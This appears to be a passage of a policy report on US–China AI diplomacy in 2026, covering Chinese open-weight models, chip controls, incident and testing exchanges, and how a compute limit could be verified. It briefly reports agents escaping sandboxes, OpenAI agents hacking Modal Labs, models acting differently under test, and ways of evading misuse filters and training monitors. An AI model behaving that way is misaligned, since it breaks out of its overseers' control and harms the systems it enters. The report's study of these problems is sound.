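On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months on it, and their main cases were Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. The committees found that the models spread because they are cheap,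 easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at a similar price.

The chairs compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned against the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, since a company can rename a model and build it into another product.

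Their evidence on hacking is more serious for diplomacy. In September an American developer found that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. That autumn, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

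The chairs treat this as a reason for Americans to protect themselves. Their recommendations fall under five headings, including "Build the American Alternative" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", and the closest to diplomacy is "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies". But the same evidence is also a good argument for talking to Beijing, because criminals can use a downloaded model to attack Chinese banks as easily as Korean ones, and neither government can recall the weights once they are public.

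An agreement to hold back the most dangerous weights would still be difficult for China. Its State Council, or cabinet, wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and free models are one of the most attractive things China can offer poorer countries. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, their American competitors would gain customers. Beijing would see such an agreement much more as a prisoner's dilemma than as a shared safety measure.

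China may restrict some releases even without an agreement with Washington. According to the House chairs, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairs see this as a plan to charge customers once they depend on the technology. Such limits could also keep criminals from getting the weights of the most capable models.

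### Controls first or cooperation first

Supporters of strict controls argue that the United States should secure its lead before it offers restraint. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a rival close behind risks being overtaken if it is careful. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Anthropic called for tighter controls in July because Chinese competitors were catching up. Two months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that regulating frontier AI would require cooperation with China. The two positions are consistent if a lead now would allow more caution later. They also suit Anthropic commercially, since it competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict.

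Controls could also make an agreement easier to enforce, because a country with few advanced chips gains less by racing in secret. If China's payoff from cheating in the prisoner's dilemma above fell from 4 to 3.5, a one-in-five chance of detection would be enough to deter it, down from one in three.

The opposite case is that China has less to gain from an agreement, because joint restraint while the United States is ahead would keep China behind. If joint restraint is therefore worth only 2 to Beijing instead of 3, the chance of detecting cheating has to reach two thirds before honesty is Beijing's better choice. Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay and China's complaints in Geneva about chips make the same argument in political terms.

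The weakness of the controls-first argument is that the right moment for cooperation may never come. The House chairs say the assumption that Chinese models are six months behind no longer holds in cybersecurity, even after four years of controls. Supporters can reply that the gap would be even narrower without the controls, which is plausible but hard to prove. The evidence for the cooperation-first argument is also incomplete. Washington eased the controls in January 2026, but no one has linked any later Chinese safety commitment to that decision.

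### Meetings that went ahead anyway

If new restrictions made talks impossible, the two governments should have cancelled some. Mostly they didn't.

| American step | Next US–China meeting | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip rules, 25 October 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks, 15 November 2023 | 21 days |
| Guidance on Chinese companies abroad, 31 May 2026 | Talks in Chengdu, July 2026 | Over a month |
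| Distillation advisory, 8 September 2026 | First talks on AI in New York, 20 September 2026 | 12 days |
| Rule on remote access to chips, 16 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 3 days |

Preparations for the September summit also continued after a call between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in which China objected to new American curbs, according to The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026).

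This is good evidence that Beijing will talk while Washington tightens its controls. But leaders had other reasons to hold these meetings, above all trade, and as the host in Shenzhen, Xi would have spoiled his own summit by cancelling. The quarrel over subsidiaries and rare earths in autumn 2025 shows that a restriction can put a meeting at risk, and the same may happen to the AI exchange due in November 2026.

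The dates also don't show what officials would have offered in a better atmosphere. Every meeting in the table was about whether to hold talks or about each side's complaints, and none produced a limit on either country's models. Controls seem compatible with a dialogue and a telephone line. The two governments have not yet had to find out whether controls are compatible with anything that requires one side to trust the other with its technology.

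### Politics at home

A president who reaches a deal with a rival still has to defend it at home. Political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in 1988. A negotiator can sign only what domestic opponents won't overturn, and each side knows the other faces this limit.

#### Congress

Congress can write restrictions into law, which a president can't then trade away at a summit. One proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips much as it can block arms sales. Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Politicians in both parties distrust China. Biden's officials designed the first chip controls, and Republican chairs wrote the House report. The Democrats won Congress in the November 2026 midterm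 elections, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight as background to the chip rule.

Such pressure may explain the rule's timing better than the summit does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the previous week after reports about his relationship with a businesswoman from Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials were investigating over diverted chips. China's foreign ministry called the related spying accusations groundless. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. If that is right, Chinese officials could easily have mistaken a reaction to events in Washington for a message to Xi.

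#### Companies

American companies want different policies from their government. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. The government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from industry and complaints from American allies. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and it employs Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva. Airbnb and DoorDash benefit from cheap Chinese models. Companies may comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and data-centre operators will probably ask for a higher threshold. Beijing can therefore wait to see whether lobbying weakens a restriction before offering anything in exchange for easing it.

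Chinese companies have less public influence, but the government has tied their success to its own plans. An official who offered to limit open releases would be giving up part of a State Council policy.

#### Fear of looking weak

Trump needs results he can show to voters. In Shenzhen he asked Xi to "do more for our farmers", and George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, pointed out that farm purchases are much easier to agree on than AI or chips. Soybean sales visibly benefit people in states where Republicans had just lost seats, but voters can't see who benefits when an AI accident is prevented. Opponents can also portray any limit on American companies as a gift to Beijing. Trump himself has accused people who fear AI of helping China win, which would make it harder for him to explain a later change of course.

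Xi doesn't face a hostile legislature, but he has told the Chinese public that American controls are unjust. Accepting limits on Chinese AI while those controls stay in place could look like submission. That may be why ministry spokesmen made China's harshest statements in November while Xi talked about stability.

Leaders can make an agreement less politically damaging by presenting each step as their own idea. Biden and Xi published the same sentence on nuclear weapons in separate summaries, so neither had to be seen signing the other's text. Parallel steps like these suit a stag hunt, where each side wants to keep its word. But if one side could gain by breaking a limit, critics of either leader could claim that the other side was cheating, and the leader would have no evidence to answer them.

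## What rivals can share and check

Only some knowledge about AI safety can be shared without helping a rival build stronger models. Nuclear powers faced a similar problem. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and Americans would also be safer if nobody could fire a Soviet weapon by mistake.

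Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who recount this case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of joint work. It could advance the world's most capable AI, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. On these grounds, they consider verification research and writing shared protocols safer than joint infrastructure or joint testing. Their ranking does not account for benefits. Because no author lists a Chinese institution, it may also miss some of what Beijing would be afraid to reveal.

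In October 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, proposed "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments would start by exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. They would not first have to negotiate what each side must disclose. Sharing tests is harder, because a good test method can reveal what a model can do.

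### Testing methods

Testers could share their tasks, their scoring methods and the design of their sandboxes, which are sealed environments that a model should not be able to leave. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment compare such tests to car crash tests, but models keep changing after release and neither country has settled on standard tests. Matt Sheehan, who spoke alongside Chan, suggested comparing methods for measuring the risk of losing control of a model and for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

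The most sensitive part of testing to share is elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Sharing a similar discovery with a rival today would improve its models as well as its tests. A scored test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants a model to have that skill a way to measure progress.

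The side with weaker models or less testing experience, probably China at present, gains more. The United States would gain if Chinese companies used the methods to catch a dangerous model before publishing its weights. The imbalance shrinks as the gap between the two countries' models narrows. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by about 3% on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year.

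Officials can reveal less by choosing what to compare. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in shared software for running tests and in research on whether test results are reliable, such as whether a model was trained on the answers. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent offered in November could cover only these two areas.

### Incident data

An incident report, unlike an urgent alert, comes after engineers understand what happened. It might explain how an agent escaped its sandbox, what it did next and which precaution would have stopped it. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so a confidential exchange could cover cases known only inside a company. Bucknall and colleagues propose starting with a common definition of an incident and rules on who receives which details.

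A report can expose unrepaired weaknesses or a laboratory's security arrangements. It can also reveal what an unreleased model can do, which is hard to edit out because describing how an agent broke into a company also shows how skilled it is. The best-known escapes have involved American models, so at first Chinese engineers would probably learn more than they shared. The United States would benefit mainly by hearing about Chinese failures that it now learns of late or not at all.

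### Safeguards against misuse by third parties

The two governments' interests overlap most on stopping criminals and terrorists. The former officials Kimmel consulted ranked four subjects highest for combined feasibility and value: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* lists information the two sides could exchange about attempted misuse, including sample prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, suspected aims and types of attacker.

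An American company might notice someone splitting a request for malicious software into twenty innocent-looking questions. If Chinese companies know the pattern, the attacker can't simply take the same questions to a Chinese model. Chan calls switching models this way "safety arbitrage" and would also discourage it with shared, non-binding guidelines on what models should refuse to do.

People could use a description of the trick to get past a filter, so companies would have to fix the gap before sharing the description. It may also reveal how closely a company watches its users. Naming the attacker could be awkward because a hacker whom one government considers a criminal may work for the other.

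Both countries gain from this exchange, but it does little about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest joint research on this unsolved problem. Chinese defenders also lack access to the strongest American models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

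### Verification tools

Engineers from both countries could also work together to design the instruments for checking a future agreement, such as meters for data centres or software that confirms a chip's location. A meter doesn't help anyone train a better model, so neither side gains much of an advantage. Joint design also makes the instruments more useful, because neither government is likely to trust one that the other built alone.

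The work could still reveal how a country's chips are built and how it protects its data centres. A dishonest partner could also hide a flaw in the design and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would reduce that danger by publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. But a future cheat could also learn from the published designs exactly how the instrument works, so it has to resist cheating even by someone who knows its design.

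### Checking a limit on training runs

The two countries could promise that nobody on their territory will use more than 10²⁶ operations (additions and multiplications) to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses computing power as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares published proposals, whose limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt dangerous advances in AI.

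An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A cluster of 10,000 would take about 290 days to reach the limit, and a cluster of 100,000 about 29 days. Inspectors have to establish that known clusters did only what their owners declared and that there are no hidden clusters.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Readiness |
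|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the chips | Totals that don't match production and sales | Smuggled chips | Trade data now; a full registry soon |
| Confirm their location | Registered chips that have moved | Chips that nobody registered | In about a year |
| Check the workload | Unexplained use of a declared cluster | Training disguised as permitted work | Inspections and power meters now; strong proof years away |
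| Interview staff | Cheating that many people know about | A small, loyal team | Now |
| Watch from outside | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Now |

#### Declare the chips

Each government could list its AI chips by serial number, owner and site, and the other could compare the totals with production. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Even an outside research group, Epoch AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips, though a single owner is unlikely to hold them all.

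#### Confirm their location

To check where a chip is, a server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

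*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes location checks among the methods Washington could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. But with an export check, Washington learns where China's chips are while Beijing learns nothing about where America's are, so a treaty would need checks on both countries' chips. China might also refuse to rely on a secret key that an American company put in the chip.

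#### Check the workload

At a declared site, inspectors can start with simple accounting. If 50,000 chips ran for a month and the owner's declared work needed only 30,000, the owner has to explain what the other 20,000 were doing. Power meters provide a separate estimate of how hard the chips were working.

A developer can save copies of a model during training to prove later how it was trained. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the first and check whether they get the second. The copies are among the developer's most valuable secrets, so the inspectors need to use a computer that both sides trust. Researchers have not yet shown that the method works against a developer determined to cheat.

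Software can also recognise training from its pattern of power, network and memory use. It was 95% accurate on one dataset, but the users in that dataset were not trying to hide anything. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a user could disguise forbidden training as permitted work, much as people trick a chatbot's filters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's network traffic as raw evidence, which would at least mean the two sides don't have to agree on a processor they both trust.

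#### Interview staff

A secret training run that lasts for months needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might reveal it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An employee who revealed a state project to a foreign rival would risk being tried for espionage unless the agreement protected such reports.

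#### Watch from outside

Cooling equipment is the main sign of a large data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. In one trial, software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

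#### What the steps achieve together

None of the checks needs to be perfect, because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each of the five checks had a one-in-five chance of catching a violation and they worked independently, together they would catch it about two times in three. In the simple race game, that detection rate was enough to deter even a country that gained little from the agreement. But the checks are not fully independent, because a hidden site with unregistered chips escapes the first three.

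Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. For example, counters inside chips that reliably measure how much the chips are used would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Mechanisms described as "ready" are also ready only in an engineering sense. Inspectors could visit a data centre now, but only if its government let them in. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out law, commerce and sovereignty, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

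### Why the limit would weaken

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed falls by three quarters each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train when the agreement begins would take about 6 × 10²⁴ two years later. A site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years to train it at first, but only six months two years later. The training run would then be legal, and satellites could not reliably pick out a site that small.

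Ansari lists other ways to stay under the limit: further training of an existing model, distillation, enlarging a model after its first training, and giving a finished model more computing power each time someone uses it.

Negotiators could lower the limit regularly, but each cut would add sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a more direct remedy, in which software reviews the code of training runs for new algorithms. Companies would probably resist that even more than inspections. A fixed limit would still delay the strongest models for a while, because nobody could legally combine the newest methods with the largest clusters.

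### What arms control teaches

American and Soviet leaders took decades to accept inspections. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, but Moscow rejected the idea as spying. The two countries signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972. Each side checked compliance with its own means of observation, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Regular inspections of missile bases came only with a 1987 treaty. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed observation flights but set the resolution of their cameras to limit what they could reveal.

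Satellites were enough to verify the 1972 agreement because negotiators limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines. An AI agreement could do the same by limiting the number or size of very large data centres. This would be cruder than limiting training runs, since most of the work in a data centre may be harmless, but each side could check much of the other's compliance without its permission.

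The closest precedent for a numerical limit on training is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. For years, American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with new rules for verifying compliance. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment by testing their meters on a training run whose size they already know. Bucknall and colleagues suggest something similar, a shared research cluster for testing verification methods.

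James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the October discussion that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI. He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for arms control negotiations, and he preferred standards and guidelines. MacCarthy and Schonander favour an exchange without negotiation, in which each government would adopt precautions for its own reasons and tell the other about them, so neither would need to catch the other cheating.

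### What unofficial dialogues have agreed

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official (Brookings 2025). In Hass and Edelman (2026), *From Geneva*, someone who has taken part for seven years describes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats as concerns both countries share. In 2026 the dialogue produced a report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (Tech Policy Press).

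Other groups have put agreements in writing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists named several red lines, including AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, and in Venice that September they called for joint research on verification. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a meeting of former officials and experts in Beijing the same week Trump and Xi met in Busan. Its subjects included semiconductors.

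The experts' subjects are easier to find in official texts than their wording. Tech Policy Press credits the informal talks with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Bessent's early aim for the new dialogue was to keep models away from non-state actors, which was also the subject of the 2026 Brookings report. But his concern could have come solely from Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos could find unknown weaknesses in software. The incident channel agreed in September also resembles what experts had recommended. Before the summit, for example, Chan had called for an emergency hotline.

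The more technical proposals have had almost no visible effect. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended exchanges on safety evaluation, parallel exercises and common terminology. None of these appears in the September texts, nor does verification. The call for red lines in *Qiushi* was too general to be traced to the scientists' list. Chan thinks this is why official talks matter, since progress on the Chinese side depends on approval from the top.

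### The pacing letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools like these in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One published count lists 1,171 signatories, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a slightly higher number a day after the statement was published. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

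They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents had also hacked into another company, Modal Labs.

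The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They proposed no limit on training and did not say who would decide when to use the tools. That probably made the statement easier to sign for people whose employers compete. The statement does not mention China, although no tool could control the pace of all frontier AI development unless Chinese developers took part.

This research does not require a treaty. Baker and colleagues call for funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the proposed tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter and added that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A company could, for example, install power meters on its own cluster and pay outsiders to try to hide a training run from the meters.
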